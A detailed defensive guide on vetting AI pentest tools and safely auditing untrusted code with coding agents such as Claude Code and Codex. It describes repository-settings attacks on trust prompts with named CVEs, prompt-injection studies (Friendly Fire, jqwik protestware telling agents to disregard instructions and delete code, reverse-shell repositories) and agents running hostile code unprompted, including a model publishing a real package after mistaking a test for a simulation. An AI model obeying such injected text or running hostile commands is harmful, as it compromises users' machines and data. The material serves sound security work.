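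Choosing a release that is at least a week old helps because malicious releases can be caught quickly. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within hours, and one security company detected the TanStack worm within 20 minutes. But waiting also delays security fixes. AppSec Santa (2026) told some users of the scanner Nuclei to upgrade to version 3.8.0 the same day, because it fixed a flaw that let a malicious scan template run code. The consultant should read the security notices for the main dependencies and make an exception for urgent fixes.

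Before moving to a new version, the consultant should compare the old and new lockfiles. A new, unexplained package is easy to spot there, even without reading its code. According to tl;dr sec, attackers who targeted Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, added a single line to its list of dependencies, naming a malicious package that had appeared only minutes earlier.

Pinning protects against changes made after the consultant chose the version. If that version was already malicious, the pin preserves the malicious code. Pinning also does not cover anything the tool downloads later. Snyk's *ai-pentesting* (2026), an audit of a pentesting skill, warns that the skill downloads and runs Shannon each time. A consultant who pinned that skill would still get whichever version of Shannon was current that day.

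### Step 3: read the install scripts and container settings

The consultant should read these files on the repository's web page or in a plain text editor, because a coding agent opened in the folder may load the repository's settings before it reads anything. In the install script, the consultant should look for further downloads, requests for administrator rights, encoded text that a person can't read, and changes outside the tool's own folder, especially to global settings or to files that run at login.

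Container settings deserve particular attention. Anthropic rates the strength of container isolation as "setup dependent", so the word "Docker" on a tool's website says little. Here is an invented configuration with several warning signs, two of them from the Shannon issue:

```yaml
services:
  worker:
    image: example/pentest-tool:latest
    ipc: host
    security_opt:
      - seccomp:unconfined
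    env_file: .env
    volumes:
      - ${HOME}:/work
      - /var/run/docker.sock:/var/run/docker.sock
    ports:
      - "8080:8080"
```

| Setting | What it does | What the consultant should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `image: ...:latest` | Uses whatever image the publisher last uploaded under that label | Replace the label with a digest |
| `ipc: host` | Shares the host's process communication, including shared memory | Remove it; if a browser needs more memory, give the container its own |
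| `seccomp:unconfined` | Turns off the system-call filter | Remove it |
| `env_file: .env` | Passes every value in that file to the container | Pass only the values that the tool needs |
| `${HOME}:/work` | Gives the worker the whole home directory | Share only the library's folder, read-only if possible |
| `docker.sock` | Lets the container control Docker on the host | Reject it, since it amounts to control of the laptop |
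| `"8080:8080"` | Offers the tool's web page to other machines on the network | Limit it to the laptop with `127.0.0.1:8080:8080` |

Docker's seccomp filter is easy to overlook because the container runs with or without it. By default it blocks about 44 system calls, and Docker advises against changing it. If the tool stops working with the filter on, its developers should be able to say which call it needs, and the consultant can allow only that call.

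Reading the settings is the best way to catch unsafe defaults. It misses options that a launch script adds when it starts the container, so the consultant should read that script too. It also doesn't cover the code inside the image or in hundreds of dependencies, which a consultant on a fixed fee won't read.

### Step 4: list the privileges and secrets it asks for

Next, the consultant should list everything the tool requests and what each item is for. Keygraph's Shannon requires Docker, the target's source code, one model credential, internet access to the model provider and a network connection to the target. These are all reasonable for a tool that attacks a running web application. Shannon accepts either an Anthropic key or access through Amazon's or Google's cloud, but a carelessly chosen cloud credential could give access to much more than a model.

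*Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports advice from Jake Moore, an adviser at ESET, to look out for tools that request sweeping access to files or credentials for a simple task. This test is less decisive for a pentest tool, whose task isn't simple, but it still works for each kind of access the tool requests. For instance, a tool that only reads source code doesn't need cloud credentials or administrator rights.

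The list shows excessive requirements, but not what else the tool accesses. Shannon's documentation listed one model credential as required, but the version described in the public issue passed on every variable in its environment.

### Step 5: make a first run with no secrets on a harmless target

The first installation should be in a new virtual machine with no client files, saved logins or keys, because malicious code in a package can run during installation. Trent describes a package that an Anthropic model published during a cybersecurity test after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner that held credentials the code could steal.

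The consultant should first start the tool without a model key and see how far it gets. Most tools will then need one, and a new key with a low spending limit, cancelled after the trial, puts little at risk. A suitable target is a small program that the consultant wrote, with one deliberate bug, inside the same virtual machine. During the run the consultant should record:

- every network address that the tool contacts
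- files that it creates or changes outside its own folder
- programs and containers still running after it exits
- whether it found the bug

Connections to the model provider and the package registries are normal. The developers should be able to explain connections to any other address. For example, PentestGPT sends usage data by default.

A trial run catches theft during installation, undisclosed connections and many careless defaults, but it can miss code that delays its malicious behavior. ESET warns that a malicious skill may appear harmless until it receives the access it needs, and describes one skill that can rewrite itself after installation. A harmless target also contains no traps, so the trial doesn't show how the tool would handle a hostile one. The consultant should repeat the trial whenever the pinned version changes, and delete the virtual machine afterwards.

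## Opening a hostile repository without loading its settings

Starting the tool in the library's folder exposes the consultant before the audit begins, because a coding agent looks for its settings in the folder where it starts, and some of those settings are commands. This is useful for a team working on its own code, since everyone who downloads the project gets the same setup. In an audit, it lets the library's author configure the agent doing the audit.

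Attackers already use project files and coding agents' settings to run commands on developers' machines. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. In another case, three malicious JavaScript packages added commands to Claude Code's settings, and Claude Code ran them whenever someone reopened an affected project.

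### Files that run commands and files that persuade the model

A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically at a set moment, such as when a session starts or after each file edit. An MCP server definition can name a local program, which the agent launches to find out what tools it offers. Less obviously, environment settings can change which program starts when the agent calls an ordinary one such as Git. Datadog Security Labs used them to make Claude Code run a file from the repository without any hook or MCP server.

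The harness can run these commands before the model receives any text, so even a model that resists every prompt injection offers no protection against them.

Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` contain written guidance for the agent and don't execute code, but the harness gives them unusual authority. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex walks from the project's top folder down to the folder where it started, takes at most one instruction file from each, and joins them into its prompt, up to 32 KiB by default. Later files override earlier ones. Because the harness loads `AGENTS.md` as instructions, an attacker who writes one doesn't have to get the model to mistake data for instructions, as they would with a README.

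eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that OpenAI documented `AGENTS.md` as untrusted input after researchers used it for a lasting prompt injection. That is an odd status for a file that Codex adds to its own guidance.

A permission rule that approves an action in advance has no effect until the model attempts that action, which then runs without the user's confirmation. Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, treats such rules as a separate route to code execution. An attacker could use an instruction file to get the model to attempt a command and a permission rule to approve it.

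| In the repository | When it takes effect | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hooks (`.claude/`, `.codex/`) | At set moments in a session | Run commands directly |
| MCP server definitions (`.mcp.json`, `.codex/config.toml`) | When the agent starts | Run a program directly |
| Environment settings (`.claude/settings.json`, `.env`) | When the agent or one of its programs reads them | Change which program runs or where traffic goes |
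| Editor and container settings (`.vscode/`, `.devcontainer/`) | When an editor opens the folder or builds its container | Run commands without the agent |
| Skills | When the agent loads them | Persuade the model; some also run commands |
| Permission rules | When the model requests a listed action | Remove the question to the operator |
| `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` | From the first prompt | Persuade the model |

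### Flaws in the trust prompt

The main defence is the trust prompt, which the agent shows when someone starts it in a new folder. Most of the flaws that researchers disclosed in 2025 and early 2026 came from actions the agent took before the user answered.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that Check Point Research found in Claude Code. In the earliest, Claude Code ran a repository's hooks as soon as the user accepted the prompt. According to Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, the prompt had not made clear that accepting would let project files run. Anthropic therefore changed the wording, but Claude Code still ran the hooks once the user accepted.

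Donenfeld and Vanunu then found that a repository could approve its own MCP servers, which started before the user had time to read the prompt. This flaw is CVE-2025-59536, and INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes it as a bug in the startup trust dialog (*CVE-2025-59536*, 2025).

In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry traced a less obvious cause to Git. Claude Code ran several Git commands at startup to learn about the project, and Git's configuration can name other programs for Git to run. Anthropic removed one of those commands in version 2.0.34, but Nizry still achieved code execution through another in version 2.0.50. Microsoft and JetBrains had already fixed the same mistake in their editors.

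Two flaws from 2026 let a repository avoid the trust prompt. According to *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, Claude Code read the permission mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes the second flaw, which let a repository pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted if the attacker could guess that folder's location. Intruder lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as vulnerable to the second flaw, so it appeared ten releases after the first was fixed. A new virtual machine helps against the second flaw because it contains no trusted folders to imitate.

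CVE-2026-21852 let a repository steal the operator's API key by changing the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the full key, before anyone had answered the prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key also gave access to its workspace, a storage area that several keys can share, and so to files that colleagues had uploaded. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists the flaw's severity as 5.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for each of the other two flaws Check Point reported. A consultant who keeps several clients' documents in one workspace should probably treat it as more serious than a 5.3.

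Donenfeld and Vanunu report that, since the fix, Claude Code sends nothing until the user accepts the prompt. Utevsky reports that it no longer takes this setting from a repository at all, and dates the change to version 2.0.65. That version looks too early, since Claude Code had already reached 2.0.71 by 16 December 2025 and Donenfeld and Vanunu date the fix to 28 December. It is safer to assume the weaker fix, which might still let a repository redirect the traffic once the user accepts the prompt.

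Codex had a similar problem. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, found that a repository could make Codex read settings from a folder in the repository and start the MCP servers listed there without asking the user. They tested OpenAI's fix in version 0.23.0 and found that it worked, although INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) lists 0.23.0 as still vulnerable. The disagreement hardly matters to a consultant who has installed the later version 0.146.0 for the Plugin4Shell fix.

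| Flaw | Cause | Made public | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code hooks (GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6) | Prompt did not explain what would run | 29 August 2025 | New wording, 26 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | MCP servers started before consent | 3 October 2025 | Claude Code 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2025-61260 | Codex loaded settings from the repository without asking | 1 December 2025 | Codex 0.23.0, according to the finders |
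| Nizry's findings | Git and project settings ran commands before consent | After the fix | Claude Code 2.0.71, December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Redirected requests exposed the key | 21 January 2026 | Claude Code, 28 December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Repository could suppress the prompt | 20 March 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.53 |
| CVE-2026-40068 | Repository could imitate a trusted folder | 24 April 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.84 |

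### TrustFall and the meaning of consent

TrustFall covers what happens after the user accepts the prompt. Utevsky tested Claude Code 2.1.129 and the command-line versions of Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In all four, a repository could both define and approve an MCP server, which started as soon as the user accepted the prompt. The server ran outside any sandbox with the user's full access, and the model didn't have to do anything. All four preselected "yes", so pressing Enter was enough to accept.

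Gemini CLI's prompt listed the MCP servers by name. Cursor's warned about MCP servers without listing them, while Claude Code's and Copilot's asked only about trusting the folder. Claude Code's prompt was clearer before version 2.1, when it warned that the repository's MCP file could run code and offered to open the project with those servers off.

Utevsky also finds Claude Code's warnings inconsistent. A repository that tries to turn off permission prompts triggers a separate red warning with "no" preselected, but one that starts its own MCP servers does not, even though a server can do harm without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces and that the warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them.

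Anthropic declined to treat TrustFall as a vulnerability. It holds that accepting the prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration, so only execution before acceptance breaks the trust boundary. Immersive Labs received a similar answer in August about the case in *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), in which the user had trusted a repository months earlier. A stranger had since proposed a change on a new branch (a separate version of the code) that contained a hostile MCP definition. Switching to the branch and opening Claude Code was enough to run it. Anthropic replied that trusting a folder covers anything later checked out into it, as it does in Visual Studio Code.

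This rule is reasonable for a team working on its own code. The team wants its shared settings to load, and people soon stop reading a prompt that returns after every update. The rule works badly for an auditor. Claude Code asks whether the user created or trusts the project, and an auditor's truthful answer is no, because the audit is meant to find out whether the project can be trusted. Immersive Labs complains that there is "no middle ground", since anyone who refuses can't use the tool. Visual Studio Code, by contrast, has a restricted mode for reading untrusted files.

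Immersive Labs suggests recording a fingerprint of each settings file when the user grants trust, and asking for trust again if the file changes. Codex already does this for hooks, but Datadog Security Labs notes that the fingerprint covers only the hook's definition, so an attacker could change the script it runs without changing the definition.

Better trust prompts would help developers more than auditors, who would still have to judge a stranger's settings before starting work. The consultant should accept the prompt only for folders they created.

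### What current versions do by default

Late-2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex no longer have the flaws in the table above, but both still run some repository settings after the operator grants trust. Datadog Security Labs confirmed this for both agents in August 2026.

| Situation | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator refuses trust | Does not open the folder | Skips the repository's `.codex/` settings, hooks and rules |
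| Hooks in a trusted repository | Run without a separate review | Need separate approval when new or changed |
| MCP servers in a trusted repository | Can start without another question | Start without another question |
| Settings that redirect the agent's traffic | Have no effect before trust; accounts differ on what happens afterwards | Have no effect, and Codex prints a warning |

The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* and the Datadog tests. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists what Codex skips in an untrusted project. `AGENTS.md` is not on that list, so the consultant should assume it still loads.

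According to Anthropic's security page, Claude Code requires a trust check for new MCP servers. However, Utevsky and Immersive Labs both saw servers start without a separate check, so it would be unwise to rely on one.

According to the same page, Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively. Many AI pentest tools run it that way, so the consultant never sees a prompt. Utevsky demonstrated the consequence on Anthropic's official GitHub action, which automatically runs Claude Code on proposed changes and turns on the repository's MCP servers, so the attack needed no keypress. Before using a tool that starts Claude Code unattended, the consultant should search the tool's code for the options it passes to Claude Code.

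### Fetch the code without running anything

The consultant should do all of this in a disposable virtual machine without valuable credentials and download the library with plain Git. Opening it in an editor or asking the agent to fetch it would load the settings too early.

```sh
git clone --branch v2.4.0 https://example.com/library.git original
git -C original rev-parse HEAD
cp -a original review
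rm -rf review/.git
mkdir start
```

These commands fetch the version that the client uses, print its commit hash for the records, and make a working copy without Git's configuration. An ordinary clone creates a new Git configuration instead of copying the author's. A zip file or a copied folder may include the author's `.git` folder, which made Nizry's attack possible, so the consultant should delete that folder before running any Git command there. Installing dependencies and building the library can also execute its code, so both should wait.

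### List and remove the agent settings

The next command lists the usual settings and instruction files at every level of the working copy:

```sh
find review \( -iname '.claude*' -o -iname '.codex' \
  -o -iname '.mcp.json' -o -iname 'CLAUDE*.md' \
  -o -iname 'AGENTS*.md' -o -iname '.env*' \
  -o -iname '.vscode' -o -iname '*.code-workspace' \
  -o -iname '.devcontainer*' -o -iname '.git' \
  -o -type l \) -print
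```

The last condition finds symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Utevsky mentions a later attack in which a disguised file copy wrote hostile settings through such a link after the user had accepted the prompt, so the consultant should repeat the search before every restart of the agent. Users of other agents should add those agents' folders to the list.

The consultant should move everything on the list out of `review` and read it in a plain text editor. They should keep the untouched copy in `original`, because a hostile hook would itself be an important finding. An instruction file may also contain useful notes on building the library, which the consultant can rewrite in the request to the agent.

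An empty result doesn't prove that the repository is safe. Datadog Security Labs points out that a reviewer has to find every hiding place because an attacker needs only one.

### Start in a clean folder with project settings off

The agent should start in the empty `start` folder, with the library as an additional folder to read. The trust prompt then concerns a folder whose contents the consultant knows. If the audit only requires reading, Claude Code can start like this:

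```sh
cd start
claude --restricted --strict-mcp-config --add-dir ../review
```

Anthropic's *CLI reference* explains the options. Restricted mode removes the built-in tools that run commands, confines the file tools to the working folders, and ignores user and project settings. It needs version 2.1.248 or later, so the version that fixed Plugin4Shell is too old. The second option excludes every MCP server the consultant has not named on the command line. With `--add-dir`, Claude Code ignores most settings in the added folder but still loads its skills, which is another reason to remove them beforehand.

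If the agent has to run commands, `--safe-mode` is the nearest alternative. It turns off hooks, skills, plugins, MCP servers and `CLAUDE.md`, but permissions work as usual, so the consultant should also add `--setting-sources user`, which leaves out both kinds of settings file a repository can carry. Running commands also allows attacks that need no settings file.

These options can also turn off the pentest tool. Safe mode, for example, would remove RAPTOR's instructions and skills. To use RAPTOR, the consultant should leave safe mode off, start Claude Code in the vetted RAPTOR folder and add the cleaned library from outside that folder. With ptai, the consultant has to name its MCP server through `--mcp-config`.

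Some tools start Claude Code with options that the operator can't easily change. For those, Utevsky recommends a managed settings file, which applies to the whole machine and overrides any settings in a repository. It can turn off automatic approval of project MCP servers and fix which actions Claude Code can take without asking. The recommended settings don't cover hooks or environment settings, so they work best as a backup to other protections.

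In Codex, the consultant should mark the library as untrusted and still remove its instruction files. If Codex starts in a subfolder of a trusted library, it loads every `.codex/config.toml` between the top folder and that subfolder. Marking the library as untrusted does not turn off the consultant's own hooks and settings, but a new virtual machine shouldn't have any.

### Confirm what loaded

Before giving the agent any work, the consultant should check that the options kept the repository's settings from loading. Asking the model is a poor test, since its context may not include what the harness ran before the first prompt. Reading `.mcp.json` isn't enough either. Anthropic notes that plugins and account-level connectors can add servers that the file does not list.

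Claude Code can write a startup log with `--debug-file`, and `/permissions` shows the rules in force. Claude Code always reports session-start hooks in non-interactive runs with streaming output. Codex prints a warning when it ignores a setting that would redirect its traffic. Outside the agent, the consultant can watch running processes. Datadog Security Labs recommends looking for Git, Python, Node.js or a shell starting from inside the project, especially before the first prompt.

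A test run is more convincing than any of these checks. The consultant makes a folder containing a hook that creates an empty file and an instruction file that asks the agent to begin every answer with an unusual word. The consultant adds this folder in place of the library and starts the agent with the same options. If the file appears or the agent uses the word, some project settings are still loading. The test takes a few minutes, and the consultant should repeat it after each update of the agent, since a new version introduced at least one of the flaws above.

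## Reviewing hostile source code with an agent that can run commands

Removing the repository's settings stops the harness from loading them, but the agent still reads the library and can run part of it. An attack through the library doesn't require a bug in Claude Code or Codex. The consultant has already allowed the agent to run commands, so the library's author only has to make a harmful one look useful.

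### How a request to review code ends in running it

An agent checking the library for vulnerabilities will probably read the documentation early, because it explains what the library does and which commands to run, such as those that build it or run its tests. These commands would help with an audit, so running them looks like part of the job.

The risk depends heavily on what the agent is asked to do. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid data-stealing code in 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four ordinary tasks in them. Over 1,920 runs, the theft succeeded 45.5% of the time when the task was running the tests, 24.9% for installing the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

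Agents also warned the user much less often when running tests (8.2%) than when installing (30.9%), although they opened the poisoned file in most runs of both kinds. Two runs on the JavaScript library axios suggest a reason. The agent installing axios checked a setup file and found the hostile command before running it. In the other run, where the task was to run the tests, the agent treated a test file as a tool to use rather than something to check. It ran the file and kept fixing and rerunning tests without comment.

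An audit that installs the library and runs its tests includes the two riskiest of the four jobs. But 45.5% is not an estimate for the consultant's audit, because none of the jobs was a security review and Codex ran without restrictions.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent written security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. The agent gave more warnings, but successful attacks did not clearly decrease, often because the warning came too late to stop the code. A consultant who adds "don't run anything suspicious" to the request will probably get a similar result.

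### Friendly Fire

The closest published test of the consultant's job is Friendly Fire (July 2026), by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute. They added a hostile program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. Geopy's own code never calls this program. They also added documentation that made running the program look like a routine security check, and harmless source code that appeared to be the program's source. Then they asked the agent, in one plain sentence, to perform security testing on the folder.

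Milanov and Khlaaf ran the attack on Claude Code 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex 0.142.4 with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in the modes where a classifier approves commands. The agents read the documentation, examined the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking anyone. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models.

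In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files weren't part of the published geopy, and in others Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Both models still ran the program. Milanov and Khlaaf also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether geopy's source contained any prompt injections, and neither model found one, so the consultant can't rely on that question as a check.

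Updating the agent doesn't solve the problem. The Hacker News notes that the listed versions are only those the researchers tested, and that there is no patch to wait for. Three of the four Claude Code versions tested are newer than the one that fixed Plugin4Shell. Starting the agent in a clean folder doesn't help much, because the main attack used ordinary documentation and no settings files. Variants that used the agents' own instruction files also worked, so removing those files is still worthwhile.

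The study shows that the attack can work, but not how often. Milanov and Khlaaf report repeating it "numerous times, with success" but don't give the number of attempts or failures. They also had no comparison condition, such as the same library without the misleading documentation. A test that asked the agent to read the code without running it would have been especially useful, since "security testing" can reasonably include running a security check.

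The attack ended once the program had run, and the researchers didn't escape from a sandbox. The Hacker News reports that the command ran directly on the host in the tested setup. However, AI Now's account doesn't give Codex's sandbox settings, so it is unclear how much the sandbox would have limited the damage.

### Harm from outside the repository's files

Friendly Fire put the hostile program in the repository, where a careful auditor could find it. Mozilla's 0DIN security team has demonstrated an attack using a repository that contained no malicious instructions or code, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*. Claude Code followed the repository's installation steps, which opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. eWeek covered the attack on 1 July in *Clean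 GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* describes an attack that opened a reverse shell after the user had only asked Claude Code to initialise a project. The attack used three levels of indirection, each of which looked innocuous. The repository was clean, so the harmful part presumably arrived from elsewhere during setup, in which case even a perfect review of every file would have missed it. Cutting the worker off from the network would have prevented the reverse shell, which has to connect to the attacker.

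On 25 May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, released version 1.10.0 with an instruction for AI agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code, as Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports. The library printed this text during test runs but hid it from a person at a terminal, while leaving it in the raw output that an agent receives.

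*Protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that a user found the instruction two days later, after an automatic dependency update. The maintainer considers generative AI unethical, and the release notes strongly discourage using the new version with coding agents.

*When the maintainer is the attacker* describes a session in which Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, spotted the instruction the first time it ran the tests, told the user, refused to act on it and traced it to the jqwik package. According to the AI Now Institute, some other agents did not stop the attack.

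The jqwik text was an explicit order to destroy the user's work, the kind of injection that Pasquini and colleagues found mostly fails now. Friendly Fire gave no such order, so the two results are compatible, and Claude Code's success with jqwik is little evidence that it would resist a better-disguised injection. The jqwik text was in the output of a dependency, so someone who read only the audited library's source code would not have seen it.

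### Four levels of permission

The consultant can give the agent anything from no commands at all to unlimited execution.

| Mode | What it permits | What it costs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only review | Reading and searching files | No builds, tests or confirmed findings | Text that misleads the agent about the code |
| Approval of every command | Whatever the operator accepts | Somebody has to stay at the keyboard | Hostile commands that look routine, especially to a tired operator |
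| Approval by a classifier | Commands that the classifier judges safe | Little attention | Deception that makes a hostile command look like part of the job |
| Unrestricted execution | Anything that the account or sandbox allows | No attention | Everything that the model itself doesn't refuse |

Read-only review is the only mode in which the agent cannot run the library's code, if the harness enforces it, as Claude Code's restricted mode does. The consultant gets more false alarms in this mode because nobody has tested the suspected flaws. The library's author can still influence the report, for instance with a comment claiming that a dangerous function is safe. That could lead the client to keep using a bad library, but it wouldn't give anyone control of the laptop.

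Approving every command works only as long as the operator reads the approval prompts. In one run that Zhu and colleagues describe, a single request led to 52 tool calls. The operator would see fewer prompts than 52, because reading a file usually needs no approval, but a week of audits could still produce hundreds, nearly all for harmless actions. Anthropic's documentation calls the result "prompt fatigue". The AI Now Institute also cites automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, and doubts that human approval would stop many attacks like its own.

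Even an alert operator might have approved the Friendly Fire command, because it looked like a security check that the project recommends. The Hacker News suggests watching for any program or script that only the documentation told the agent to run. The consultant could make this a firm rule by refusing any command that executes a file from the library until they know what the file does, which is much easier than judging each command on its merits.

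Using a classifier to approve commands avoids the fatigue of human reviewers, but the classifier relies on much the same misleading evidence as the agent. In Codex, it decides on requests that would otherwise go to a person, such as a command that needs more access than the sandbox allows. The AI Now Institute calls its setup "out-of-the-box" because it added no plugins or other configuration, but The Hacker News notes that the operator still has to turn on the classifier modes.

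Codex's defaults are stricter. In early 2026, its default sandbox blocked network access and confined file edits to the working folder, though users could loosen both limits. A hostile program might still run there, but it would have trouble sending the consultant's files anywhere or altering the rest of the laptop. The sandbox enforces both limits even when the classifier makes a mistake.

Many AI pentest tools let the agent run commands without restriction. The consultant should allow this only on a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable.

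### How well current models resist prompt injection

Attacks on agents are still rare in public repositories. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, and the README files of more than two million repositories, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks in the issues, pull requests and comments, and 4 in the README files. When they replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small, fast model obeyed 19% and the other four obeyed none. The small model also obeyed none once hidden comments were stripped out.

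That count covers only hidden text, so it would have missed Friendly Fire, whose documentation was in plain view. The attacks Nakibly and Babo found also mostly targeted a project's own agents, such as those that sort bug reports. Anybody can write a bug report, and The Hacker News mentions an attack by the security company Tenet that used a fake one to trick coding agents 85% of the time. The consultant should therefore keep the agent away from the project's issue tracker unless the audit requires it.

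The best models now resist most known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks from a public competition run by Gray Swan. An adaptive attacker, who sees each failure and tries again, does much better. The paper tested this by giving a group of AI agents up to 320 attempts in each of 100 invented scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon as the target resisted in 66 scenarios, while the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in only one.

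Those scenarios involved ordinary office and household tools, and the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant action. A model might be more careful about running an unknown program. The researchers had also turned off Google's defences around its own models. The gap between models still matters to a consultant who wants to use a local open-weight model to avoid sending the client's code to a provider, because that choice may make the agent much easier to hijack.

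A model's score also depends on how capable the attacker is. Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker Gemini models in every scenario over the first 150 attempts, but it resisted an equally capable attacker in 87% of scenarios. As attackers get better models, an old score will overstate the protection.

Anthropic's own tests found much lower attack rates. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5 (the technical report that accompanies the model), as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. Friendly Fire still worked on Opus 4.8, so a rate of about 2% on the developer's test does not rule out an attack that works repeatedly. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but the same Friendly Fire attack worked on both.

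Outside readers don't always agree with the developers about whether resistance to prompt injection is improving. Anthropic's system card says that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both could be right, since the card covers several tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September models, says that resistance to indirect injection improved again.

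OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show a similar difference between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for direct chat attacks and a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content. A consultant reading a system card should look for the failure rate on tools and outside content, because a repository is outside content.

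Tests on poisoned repositories, which are closer to the consultant's job, can give much higher attack success rates than Anthropic's. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) poisoned repositories automatically and succeeded 65% of the time against Claude Code and up to 75% against other agents. They could refine each attack against the agent before counting it as a failure, but a patient attacker with a copy of Claude Code could do the same.

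| Test | Target | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden attacks found on GitHub (Nakibly and Babo) | One small, fast model; four others | 19%; none |
| Known attacks from a competition (Kurakin and colleagues) | Recent Gemini and some Claude models | Under 1% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding tasks (Digital Applied) | Claude Fable 5; Opus 4.8 | 0.41%; 2.09% |
| Up to 320 adaptive attempts per scenario (Kurakin and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Argon; three open-weight models | 34%; 99% each |
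| Repositories poisoned automatically (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Code | 65% |

These percentages measure different things, so the table can't rank the models, but it suggests that the attacker's effort matters at least as much as the choice of model.

### What a 1% failure rate means over many audits

Suppose an agent runs the attacker's code in 1% of the hostile repositories it reviews. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* hostile repositories is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 repositories. To keep that chance below 5% for 100 repositories, the rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000 or lower.

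The outcomes probably aren't independent, because the consultant uses the same model and settings each time and an attacker can reuse a disguise that works, as Friendly Fire did on four models. With the same 1% average failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would then be lower than 63%, but a consultant who had one failure would be more likely to have several.

Most repositories aren't hostile either. If 5 of the 100 were, a 1% failure rate would give about a 5% chance of at least one failure. But if the attackers behind those five had prepared as thoroughly as Yang and colleagues, and their attacks succeeded 65% of the time, the chance would be more than 99%. The consultant can't know which case applies. Even a 5% chance is hard to accept, because a single failure on a laptop that holds other clients' files could cost far more than the fee for one audit.

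### Whether to use such agents on untrusted code at all

The AI Now Institute advises against giving untrusted data to any AI agent that can execute arbitrary code or access a security-critical environment, which it defines to include the host. It gives the same advice for agents whose output informs security decisions. An audit informs security decisions, so the advice, read literally, would rule out even a read-only review inside a sandbox.

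In its technical report, the AI Now Institute addresses this advice to organisations with safety-critical operations. In its summary for a general audience, it gives broader advice, telling organisations not to use such agents at all in "sensitive contexts such as cyber defense". The institute also opposes the US government's push to adopt AI for cyber defence and presents Friendly Fire as a reason to reconsider.

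In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that more training can't remove the weakness but disputes the conclusion. He argues that Friendly Fire exploits one bad arrangement, in which a single process has untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to a sensitive machine, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He recommends separating these three and controlling the agent more strictly while it runs.

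The Hacker News reports that the attack needs an agent that can run commands, is in one of the opt-in modes, and is working on code the operator doesn't control. A developer who keeps the default settings and works on their own code is therefore not exposed to it. An auditor always works on code they don't control, and an autonomous tool usually runs commands in one of those modes or a less strict one.

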